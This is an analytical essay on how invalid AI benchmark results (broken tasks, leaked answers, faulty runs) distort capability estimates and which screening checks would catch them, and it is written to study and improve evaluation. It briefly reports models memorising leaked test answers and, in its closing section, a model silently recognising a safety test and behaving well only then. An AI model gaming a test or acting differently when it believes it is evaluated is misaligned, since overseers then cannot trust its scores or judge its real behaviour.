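The nearest study in scale is *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. It reviewed more than 440 AI benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*. It did not measure how often surveys use invalid scores. Counting every survey that uses a benchmark with some weakness would not be useful, because nearly all of them do. A useful count would need a stricter definition, such as scores that someone has publicly withdrawn or shown to be wrong.

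The cases traced here are too few to estimate a rate, and they aren't typical. SWE-bench was among the most widely reported coding benchmarks, and OpenAI announced its faults. The Toner-Rodgers paper was famous before MIT disowned it. People who maintain syntheses are probably less likely to hear about an obscure preprint with a wrong table, so they may correct such errors even less often.

A proper count could start with the 6,018 papers that authors withdrew from arXiv because of critical errors. Researchers could pick out those that report AI evaluation results, search for surveys that cite them, and compare the dates, as Xu and colleagues did for trials. They could also start from MLPerf's public log of invalidated results, because each result has an identification number. Both methods would miss scores that a survey or dashboard copied without naming the source.

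## How far can invalid benchmark results move an AI capability estimate?

Excluding tasks that researchers considered faulty raised the average score by about 13 percentage points on one benchmark and by 5 to 10 on another. In a different study, giving no credit for leaked questions lowered one model's average by almost 17 points. Whether the ranking also changes depends mainly on whether a fault affects all models alike. A fault that affects them alike has little effect on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, but leaked answers that help only some models still distort it.

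### The arithmetic of one benchmark

Suppose auditors have sorted a benchmark's tasks into sound and broken ones. A model's score is then a weighted average:

**observed score = sound share × pass rate on sound tasks + broken share × pass rate on broken tasks**

Only the pass rate on sound tasks measures the model's ability. Subtracting it from the observed score gives the error:

**error = broken share × (pass rate on broken tasks − pass rate on sound tasks)**

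The rule for how far broken tasks shift a benchmark score has the same form as the rule for how far a retracted study shifts a pooled result. Broken tasks make a score too low if they reject correct work and too high if they accept incomplete work. If a model happens to pass the broken tasks at the same rate as the sound ones, they don't change its score.

If about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, as OpenAI estimates, at least 10.3 points of the best model's 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 34% of those tasks, probably with help from lenient tests or leaked solutions.

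This minimum doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low, since several combinations produce 80.3%:

| Pass rate on broken tasks | Pass rate on sound tasks |
|---|---|
| 34% | 100% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 72% |

The model's real ability could be about 8 points below its reported score or 20 points above it. Outsiders can't tell which row is closest because OpenAI hasn't published its list of broken tasks.

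The minimum also depends on what counts as broken. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent read the same 731 tasks. It found major faults in only 85 of them (11.6%). If only those are broken, the sound tasks could supply up to 88.4 points, so the best model need not have passed any broken ones. The agent found minor faults in another 142 tasks, where a competent programmer could work out what the tests require, but only with deliberate effort. Including these tasks brings the total to 31%, close to OpenAI's estimate.

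Broken tasks can put two models in the wrong order if one passes more of them than the other. Suppose 30% of a benchmark is broken, and model A passes 80% of the sound tasks while model B passes 70%. If neither can pass a broken task, they score 56% and 49%, so the order is right but the gap shrinks from ten points to seven. If B has memorised enough solutions to pass 60% of the broken tasks, it scores 67%, 11 points more than A.

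### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is close to the case where no model can pass a broken task. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The human review that followed found more. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems in the three lower tiers and 12 in Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch AI also removed five from the lower tiers and seven from Tier 4. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), 338 problems remain, so the original had 350, of which 147 (42%) were faulty.

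In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems (38%) were faulty. Claude Fable 5 scores 88% on the corrected version. If it solved 88% of the sound problems in the original version and none of the faulty ones, it would have scored about 55%, so the errors would have lowered its score by about 33 points.

The formula also explains why the correction raised scores but left the ranking broadly similar. If no model can pass a faulty problem, the errors multiply every score by the same number, here a little under 0.6. This makes the gaps between models look smaller but can't change their order.

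The errors also affected a forecast. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. Models had solved 57% of the problems by then, and Epoch AI concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. But the later audit implies that only about 58% of the problems were sound. Models may have passed a few of the faulty problems, but much of what looked too difficult for them was probably faulty too.

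### Leaving out the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues could test how faulty tasks affect scores on five benchmarks because each model's result on each task is public. For this test, their AI auditor also read records of the models' attempts. When they removed every task it flagged, the mean score rose by 12.8 points on DABstep (a test of data analysis), 9.9 on SWE-bench Verified, and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.

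These figures include minor faults. When Wang and colleagues left out only tasks with major faults, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by about five points. That is probably the better estimate of the faults' effect on scores, because passing a task with a minor fault still takes some skill. The findings of major faults were also more reliable. Human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, but with only 63% of a sample of minor findings from various benchmarks.

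One objection is that the auditor could see which tasks the models had failed, so it might have mistaken difficult tasks for broken ones. Removing difficult tasks raises scores even if the tasks are valid. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the auditor also flagged many tasks that the models had passed. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the mean would still rise if the auditor were only somewhat more likely to flag difficult tasks.

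Removing all flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified left the top three systems in place but changed the ranks of some others considerably. EPAM's system, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, fell from fifth to thirteenth. Sonar's, built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, rose from fifteenth to seventh. EPAM's system had solved ten more of the 500 tasks than Sonar's, but it solved about two fewer of the roughly 400 that remained. These changes in rank look large partly because the scores were so close, with less than one point separating fourth place from fifteenth after the removal.

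The systems' gains differed more on Terminal-Bench 2, which has only 89 tasks. Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex gained 12.2 points and rose from seventh to second, while ForgeCode with Claude Opus 4.6 gained 6.4 and fell from second to fifth.

Other subjects may have a larger share of broken tasks. A wider audit covered 168 benchmarks, using only the tasks and not the models' attempts. The auditor found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks it read, with 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment. By the formula, safety scores could therefore be much further from the truth than mathematics scores. But people checked a sample of these findings on 12 benchmarks, none of which was a dedicated safety test, so the 42.2% is less certain than the coding figures.

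### When the answers have leaked

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four Chinese base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet trained as assistants. They gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input.

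The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced it in full, with all its answer options and the correct answer. They then recalculated the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Reported average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions left out (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 84 |
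| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 80 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 78 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when its leaked questions count as wrong. This rule is harsh because a model may be able to answer a leaked question without having seen it. Qin and colleagues found that 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, had leaked to ERNIE, so its adjusted score can't exceed 14.6%, whatever its ability. It scores 14.2%, so it answered about 97% of the remaining questions correctly.

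The last column of the table instead excludes the leaked questions, as a reviewer would exclude a retracted trial. Its figures are recalculated from the study's scores and leakage rates for each benchmark. ERNIE stays in first place with almost the same average.

That treatment is probably too generous. On MBPP+, a programming test, ERNIE wrote out 45% of the questions but reproduced the exact reference code for only 7%. The strict rule counts only the 7% as leaked, so the recalculation still includes many questions the model had probably seen. ERNIE's real ability is probably somewhere between the two figures, and the study can't establish whether it should rank first or last.

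The leakage raised scores on at least some tests. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others. DeepSeek and MiMo both scored 51% on the whole test with no detected leakage, so ERNIE's eight-point lead over them disappears without the leaked questions.

Qin and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which other researchers had altered 89 familiar coding tasks, for example by requiring filenames in lower case. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops were similar, so Kimi stayed ahead. Memorisation may not explain the whole of either drop, because the altered tasks may also be harder.

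### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average of benchmark scores is misleading if the models took different tests, since 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It predicts each score with an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

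**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

The researchers calculated the values in four steps:

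1. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.
2. They set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1 as a starting point.
3. A program compared the expected scores with the real ones and adjusted all the values together to make the squared differences as small as possible. A small penalty discouraged extreme values.
4. They fixed the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged. So does stretching the scale and flattening all the slopes to match. The paper sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

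GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year. The public index converts the scale to larger numbers.

The program estimates how hard a benchmark is from the models' scores. If models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on this one, the program rates it as difficult. This is usually sensible, but a broken benchmark can produce the same pattern of scores and be rated as difficult too.

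### Errors that affect all models, and errors that affect some

Suppose other benchmarks have placed three models, A, B and C, at capabilities of 0, 1 and 2. The models then take a new benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. The table shows their scores if the benchmark is sound, if a fifth of its tasks are impossible, and if it is sound but model B has memorised 40% of the answers.

| Model | Capability | Sound benchmark | A fifth of tasks impossible | B has memorised 40% |
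|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| B | 1 | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| C | 2 | 73% | 58% | 73% |

The impossible tasks lower all three scores by a fifth. If the program raises the benchmark's difficulty from 1 to about 1.55, lowers the slope to about 0.82 and keeps each model's capability the same, the expected scores are 22%, 39% and 59%, all within about a point of the real ones. The error makes the benchmark look harder than it is but doesn't change the capability estimates.

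FrontierMath shows the same effect with real models. In early data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 had an index value of 150 and scored 25% on the lower tiers, while o3 had about 144 and scored 10%. A curve through those two points puts the benchmark's difficulty at about 156. Dividing both scores by 0.57, to allow for the faulty problems, raises them to 44% and 18%. A curve through the corrected scores puts the difficulty at about 151, with both models' index values unchanged. The actual index fits many models at once, so its numbers would differ.

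This absorption works less well near the top of the scale. A model with a capability of 4 would score 95% on the sound benchmark in the table, but only 76% if a fifth of the tasks were impossible. The adjusted curve predicts 88% for that model, so a score of 76% on this benchmark alone would suggest a capability of about 3. The strongest models lose the most because the formula lets scores approach 100%, while the broken tasks limit them to 80%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors limit the highest possible score. When Epoch AI knows the error rate, it divides scores by that limit, which is meant to correct the problem.

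Memorisation by one model is harder to correct. B's score of 70% corresponds to a capability of about 1.85, almost the same as C's. The program can't fit B's score by lowering its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty, because A's and C's scores would then be lower than expected. It has to raise its estimate of B's capability or fit the scores poorly.

If B has taken four similar benchmarks and memorised only this one, its estimated capability increases by about 0.2, which is more than four months of progress at the rate in the paper. With 40 similar benchmarks, the increase is only 0.02, or about two weeks. As with a retracted trial, the effect depends on the bad result's share of the evidence and on how far it is from the other results.

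Adding more benchmarks dilutes a single inflated score, but it doesn't help much if memorised answers have inflated a similar share of the added scores. Qin and colleagues found that at least 5% of the questions had leaked to ERNIE on eight of their 20 benchmarks, even without counting WinoGrande.

Leakage can also be a shared error. If every model has memorised the same share of the answers, the benchmark simply looks easier. It is more worrying if newer models have memorised more than older ones, because the index could count part of that increase as progress. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index could understate the gap between these models and proprietary ones.

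The leakage study itself contains an error that affects all four models. WinoGrande consists of pairs of almost identical sentences, so a model that sees one can often write the other without having memorised it. Qin and colleagues say that these matches are not evidence of leakage, but they still count the matched items as wrong in their adjusted scores. This lowers each model's WinoGrande score by 10 to 13 points but has little effect on the models' order.

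### Removing benchmarks from the index

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the choice of benchmarks. They removed a random selection, refitted the model, and repeated this 100 times. The median estimate of progress among the best models was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

This is reassuring about the overall trend, but it doesn't show how much any one model's value would change. Random removal is also a weak test for faulty benchmarks because, if faults are common, most random selections will still contain many of them.

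In a second test, the researchers checked for inflated scores. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared nine that large AI developers had reported in their own publications with ten that the developers had not reported. If developers trained their models for the benchmarks they report, or reported only flattering results, models should look more capable on the first group. They did, by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Because the test averaged over all the models, it could easily miss a few that had memorised a great deal.

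Some evidence suggests that combining benchmarks reduces the effect of bad ones. The researchers found that the index's capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks. SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average for every model. Faulty tasks may partly explain this, but so may specialisation, because Claude models did better on that benchmark than their overall capability would suggest. The index can't be used to tell whether a model is unusually good at coding or has seen the answers.

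A retracted trial adds one result to a meta-analysis, while a benchmark in the paper's data supplies about 35 scores on average. A faulty benchmark can therefore affect many more results, but the harm also depends on how the synthesis is used. Reviewers want to know the size of a treatment's effect, so a trial that exaggerates it biases their answer directly. People mostly use the index to compare models, and an error that lowers all the models' scores in the same way largely cancels out in those comparisons.

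Invalid results on related benchmarks can together distort a capability estimate more than a single invalid result, much as several trials by the same fabricator can distort a systematic review. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index. Including two versions of a test that share many questions has a similar effect, and a model that has memorised those questions benefits twice.

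Unlike removing a trial, removing a bad benchmark can also weaken comparisons between models. The index can compare models that took different tests only because other models took both. If few models link two groups of benchmarks, removing one benchmark makes the comparison between the groups less certain. A model with only four results, the minimum, would lose its index value if one of them were removed.

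## Which screening methods would catch invalid AI results?

Each check that medical reviewers use has a counterpart in AI evaluation. Reading the tasks and the models' attempts at them is the most effective check, and is how people found the broken tasks in both coding benchmarks. Looking up a result's status takes much less effort, but it catches a fault only after someone else has found it and recorded it where others will look.

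### Looking up a result

A medical reviewer can check a trial's identifier against the Retraction Watch database in about a minute. AI evaluation has no single equivalent, but MLPerf logs invalidated results by number, and Mizan revokes the certificates of retracted runs. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart presents as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It rates each benchmark it reviews as "verified", "flawed" or "not enough information". The project reportedly started with four verified benchmarks, nine flawed ones and two without enough information.

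Anyone who looks up SWE-bench Verified there now finds the "Flawed" label, but it probably appeared only months after OpenAI's audit.

A record of each result is also more useful than a verdict on the whole benchmark, because scores with the same name can come from different tests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI itself uses 484. The missing tasks hardly matter, since Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard by only 0.1 points. The software around the model matters far more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only this software changes scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

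A proper register would give each result a lasting identifier, linked to the exact model, testing software, benchmark version and list of tasks. Epoch AI does some of this. It numbers the versions of its SWE-bench Verified setup, which reached v2.0.3 in March 2026, and lets readers open the logs of its own runs. It also plans to tie each run to the exact revision of the code. But someone who copies a score into a survey can easily leave out the version number.

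Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, any steps taken to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a second score for that part. He would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks.

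### Checklists for benchmarks

AI's closest equivalent to INSPECT-SR is a checklist for judging a benchmark's quality. Stanford HAI's policy brief *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) divides a benchmark's life into five stages and lists criteria for each, including 14 for design and 11 for implementation. One criterion is whether subject experts helped develop the benchmark. *BetterBench* (2024) applies a similar framework to 24 benchmarks.

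*Measuring what Matters* presents its recommendations as an interactive checklist. They include preparing for training-data leakage, analysing models' errors and using statistics to compare models. The paper found that about half of the benchmarks it reviewed test abstract things such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition, and that 38% reuse material from existing tests or exams.

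SWE-bench Verified would probably have done well on many of these points. Ninety-three software developers helped select its tasks, and three people checked each one. Yet the benchmark still included the pylint task, which requires a function name that the model never sees.

Terminal-Bench 2's makers were even more careful. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and that the makers had an AI agent try to cheat on every one. The maintainers later proposed fixes to 22 of the 89 tasks. A checklist shows whether people took sensible precautions, but not whether the precautions worked. Ratings of a trial's risk of bias have a similar weakness.

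Checklists are better at warning of leakage. SWE-bench's tasks come from public code that AI developers were likely to use for training, so the risk was visible from the start. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) rated the risk as high in June 2025, eight months before OpenAI showed that models could recite solutions.

The medical checks fit Toner-Rodgers's disowned study of AI and scientific discovery better than benchmark checklists, which don't apply because the study used no benchmark. Reviewers using INSPECT-SR consider whether a team had the resources for the methods it describes. A reviewer could have asked how one PhD student got such detailed data from a company with more than 1,000 researchers, and who at the company could confirm it. MIT has not disclosed what was wrong with the data, so outsiders can't tell whether those questions would have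 exposed the problem.

### Scores and answers that don't fit

GRIM, the test for impossible averages, also works on benchmark scores. A single run on 500 tasks can only produce multiples of 0.2%. The best SWE-bench Verified score that OpenAI cited in February, 80.9%, can't come from one run on all 500 tasks, because 404 solved tasks give 80.8% and 405 give 81.0%. There is probably an innocent explanation, such as averaging several runs or leaving out some tasks, but a reader can't tell which without a record of the run. A score far below what guessing would give, like the near-zero scores on Mizan, is a stronger sign of a faulty run.

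A more powerful check uses data on which models answer which questions correctly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of summarising a model's performance by its average score. It shows that if the average captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability, the chance of a correct answer must depend only on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. This chance follows the S-shaped curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with the same slope for every question.

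Stronger models should have a better chance on every question, so results on any one question should correlate with results on the others. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, something may be wrong with it, such as an incorrect answer key.

The invented example below shows six models' results on three questions. The last row is the correlation between passing each question and the model's overall score, where 1 is a perfect match and a negative number means weaker models did better on that question.

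| Model's overall score | Sound question | Wrong answer key | Impossible question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 80% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 70% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 60% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 50% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 40% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Correlation | 0.83 | −0.68 | Can't be calculated |

Truong and colleagues mainly used a related measure, the average correlation between a question and each of the others. They ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by how suspicious they looked and had people with relevant knowledge review the top 50 in each. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had clear flaws. By comparison, a random 50 questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, would include about four invalid ones, based on earlier reviewers having marked 88 of 997 as invalid.

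Some of the faults were in the grading. On one GSM8K question whose answer is seven dollars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

Another fault made models look safer than they were. One question in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench uses heavy slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (a woman) who runs a technology company. It tests whether the model writes a negative stereotype. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about an actual bird got better safety scores.

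Truong and colleagues recommend applying the method to results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which a new benchmark won't have. Models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, which hides some faults. A valid question can also look suspicious if it tests a different skill from the rest. None of the statistical signals flagged every known invalid question in GSM8K.

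The most serious gap for AI evaluation is that screening based on patterns in model results can't detect impossible questions, because there is no pattern to analyse when every model fails. Such screening would have missed many of FrontierMath's faulty problems, as well as SWE-bench tasks that no system could pass.

Screening for leakage requires a different comparison, between a model's performance on the questions most similar to its training data and on those least similar. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that made this comparison on two older coding benchmarks and found a gap of 32–62.5%. Outsiders can rarely repeat the test on new models because it requires access to the training data. The familiar questions might also be easier, which could produce a gap even without leakage.

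### Reading tasks and transcripts

The AI equivalents of individual participant data are the tasks, the grading code and the transcripts of models' attempts. Unlike participant data, many of these are public.

Wang and colleagues automated the reading. Their system works in three steps:

1. An AI agent downloads the benchmark and collects the instructions, tests and reference answer for each task.
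2. An auditing agent imagines giving only the instructions to five experienced people in the field, and judges whether most of them could reliably produce work that the tests accept.
3. The auditor rates any problem as minor or major, points to the file that shows it and suggests a fix. A task that is hard but clear doesn't count as faulty.

The auditor can work from the task files alone or also read transcripts of models' attempts. One fault it found is in MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. One question asks what kind of building a painting was made for, and the answer key gives "royal palace". But the painting is a fresco that Fra Angelico made for a convent in Florence, so a model that recognises it and answers "religious institution" gets no credit.

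Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings that the auditor made from task files alone, compared with 92% when it also had SWE-bench Verified transcripts. Some findings were wrong. In one, the auditor objected that a test accepted only an unofficial copy of a web source, but the human reviewer did not consider this a fault.

It is harder to know how many faults the auditor missed. The best evidence comes from the proposed fixes to Terminal-Bench 2, which the maintainers prepared without seeing the audit. These fixes covered 21 faults that could mislead a model. Using transcripts, the auditor found 14 of them and nearly identified three more.

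The auditor also flagged both faulty tasks that OpenAI had described in detail in February. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the auditor ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April, and the model's training data might have included information about those two tasks.

Without transcripts, the auditor probably misses most faults in coding benchmarks. From the task files alone, it found major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's engineers had confirmed faults in at least 82, so the auditor caught at most about a quarter of those. On SWE-Bench Pro, it found major faults in 85 tasks. OpenAI's agents judged 200 tasks broken and its engineers 249, so the auditor caught at most 43% of the first group and 34% of the second. The auditor's stricter definition of a major fault may explain part of the gap.

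From the start of its SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI used models' attempts at the tasks. Engineers confirmed faults in 87% of the tasks its automated filter flagged, though this doesn't show how many faults the filter missed.

Reading successful attempts can also reveal lenient tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects judged whether they would accept code changes that the automatic grader had passed. Their projects cover 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected many of the changes. These rejections show that a pass is weaker evidence of useful work than it appears, but they don't prove that the tests were too lenient, because a maintainer can reject working code for its style.

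An outsider raised a similar problem with SWE-Bench Pro, apparently before OpenAI did. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit in which Claude compared the tasks' written requirements with their tests. Many requirements included details that no test checked. The author accepted that it might be time to retire SWE-bench Verified but pleaded with readers not to switch to SWE-Bench Pro.

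### Refitting an index without one benchmark

A leave-one-out analysis of a capability index removes each benchmark in turn, refits the index and shows which models' values change. Unlike the random removals that Ho and colleagues tried, it could identify a bad benchmark.

The analysis would work best when one model has memorised one benchmark and has few other results. If the model has results on dozens of other benchmarks, the drop in its value would be hard to distinguish from the normal differences between benchmarks.

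This check would almost completely miss faults that affect every model alike, because such faults mostly raise the index's estimate of the benchmark's difficulty. FrontierMath could have passed with 42% of its problems faulty.

Removing one benchmark at a time also fails when several share a fault, just as removing one fabricated trial leaves the fabricator's other trials in the review. Removing related benchmarks together, such as every version of SWE-bench or every score that developers reported themselves, would work better. A large change in the results would not prove that the benchmarks are invalid, because a model may be unusually good at coding.

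### Why early error estimates were too low

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified was faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved gave 10%.

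OpenAI's audit found faults in 59.4% of its 138 suspect tasks. These faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The increase has two causes, more suspect tasks and a higher share judged faulty, which the table shows separately.

| Suspect tasks | If 35% are faulty | If 59.4% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 30 tasks (6% of the benchmark) | 50 tasks (10%) |
| 138 | 48 tasks (10%) | 82 tasks (16%) |

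The small sample can't explain the gap. With 14 of 40 tasks invalid, the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 50%, or 4–9% of the benchmark if only the 85 unsolved tasks could be faulty. The estimate was too low because it relied on that assumption and because the reviewers missed some faults. Brand and Denain thought they had been strict enough to estimate an upper bound, but OpenAI had at least six engineers look at each task and found a much higher share of faults.

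The 2025 review already gave reason for alarm, because about a third of the unsolved tasks that Brand and Denain checked were invalid. The five systems had between them solved 83% of the tasks, so further progress would have to come largely from the other 17%. For comparing the best models, the share of invalid tasks in that group mattered more than the 6% share for the whole benchmark.

When scores are near the top of the scale, even a small share of invalid questions can greatly change how models rank. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K that found about 5% of its questions invalid. Correcting those questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

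FrontierMath's error estimate rose even more. Epoch AI's early estimate was about 1 in 20 problems, and the final count was 42%. Bad luck in choosing a sample is a very unlikely explanation. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain about eight faulty ones, and the chance of it containing no more than one is about 1 in 3,500. The early reviewers must have looked at faulty problems without seeing the faults. In general:

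**error rate found = true error rate × share of faults that reviewers notice**

If the true fault rate is 42%, reviewers who found 5% would have caught only about one fault in eight. That is plausible for research-level mathematics, where checking an answer can take an expert many hours. The later review had help from AI models that could solve many of the problems. OpenAI also writes that flaws have recently become easier to detect because models can inspect tasks in more depth.

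The estimate also depends on what reviewers count as an error. Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions together with one leaderboard's grading and found about 30 invalid. About 28 of those were invalid because of grading faults, which a reviewer who read only the questions and answers would have missed.

An early error rate is best treated as a minimum, especially if the tasks are hard or the reviewers didn't see any models' attempts. Authors who cite one should give its date and method, and check for a newer audit before publishing.

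The next table estimates when each check would have raised the alarm about two of these benchmarks.

| Check | SWE-bench Verified (released August 2024) | FrontierMath (released November 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Status lookup | About October 2026, on Epoch AI's hub | May 2026, when Epoch AI announced the errors |
| Checklist | At release for leakage, probably never for broken tasks | Probably never |
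| Response patterns | Once enough models had public results, but not for tasks that all of them failed | Late, if at all, because models failed most of the faulty problems |
| Reading tasks and attempts | June 2025 in part, February 2026 in full | As soon as AI models could help to check the answers |
| Leave-one-out | Probably never | Probably never |

### What the checks cost

Automated auditing is cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that reading one task's files costs about $0.60 on average, so auditing a 500-task benchmark would cost about $300, and their own audit of 34,285 tasks would have cost around $20,000. Reading long transcripts as well would cost more.

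Human review takes the most work. Terminal-Bench 2 needed about 267 hours of it, at three hours per task, and OpenAI's two audits required at least 828 and 1,430 separate task reviews by engineers. Analysing response patterns takes about a minute of computing for 1,000 questions, but it only works if someone has already paid to run dozens of models and published their answers to each question.

Survey writers who cite 50 benchmarks can't audit them all by hand. They could look up every benchmark, run an automated audit on the few that support their main conclusions, and have a person check the major findings.

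### Should a synthesis exclude every flawed benchmark?

Medical reviewers usually exclude a trial that raises serious concerns. Excluding benchmarks on the same basis would leave very little. Wang and colleagues found at least one fault in about 41% of the tasks they audited, and most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's first set of reviews were flawed. The four verified benchmarks would be just enough to give a model a value in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

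The benchmarks that passed screening would also be unrepresentative. In the automated audit, major faults were about three times as common in safety tasks and tasks based on professional work as in mathematics. Short questions with one numerical answer are easier to design correctly than realistic tasks with complicated grading. A synthesis that kept only clean benchmarks would therefore lean towards exams and underrepresent safety, where readers may need evidence most.

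Removing only the faulty tasks keeps more information, but a developer could cheat by accepting the audit's findings on tasks its model failed and disputing the rest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and publish the evidence for every finding so that others can contest it. A synthesis can reduce the risk further by setting its rule for removing tasks before anyone sees the new scores, applying that rule to every model, and reporting scores with and without the flagged tasks.

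I think exclusion makes the most sense when a fault helps some models more than others and nobody can estimate by how much, as with extensive leakage. If a fault lowers every model's score similarly, authors can keep the benchmark for comparing models and warn readers not to take the scores as measures of absolute ability. The warning matters most for dangerous abilities, because whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its absolute score.

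### What gets past every check

The final table sets the checks against five kinds of failure.

| Check | Broken tasks | Leakage | Faulty run | Fabricated study | Model recognises the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status lookup | After someone reports it | After someone reports it | If the leaderboard marks it | After someone disowns it | No |
| Checklist | Seldom | Warns of the risk | No | Perhaps, with medical checks | No |
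| Numerical checks | Some | Some, with access to training data | Yes, if the score is implausible | Some | No |
| Reading tasks and transcripts | Most, given enough attempts | If the model reveals it | Usually | If the authors share real records | If the model writes it down |
| Leave-one-out | Seldom | If it inflates one model's score on few tests | If the error is large | Shows influence, not fabrication | No |
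| **Missed by all** | Faults beyond the reviewers' expertise | Memorised answers that look like reasoning | Small, plausible errors | Consistent data with convincing records | Silent recognition |

The last column is the weakest. If a model recognises a safety test and behaves well without mentioning it, the tasks are sound, the grading is correct, the score looks normal and nothing in the transcript shows that it recognised the test. Researchers can look inside the model for signs of recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, but that requires access to the model's internals, which someone writing a survey won't normally have.
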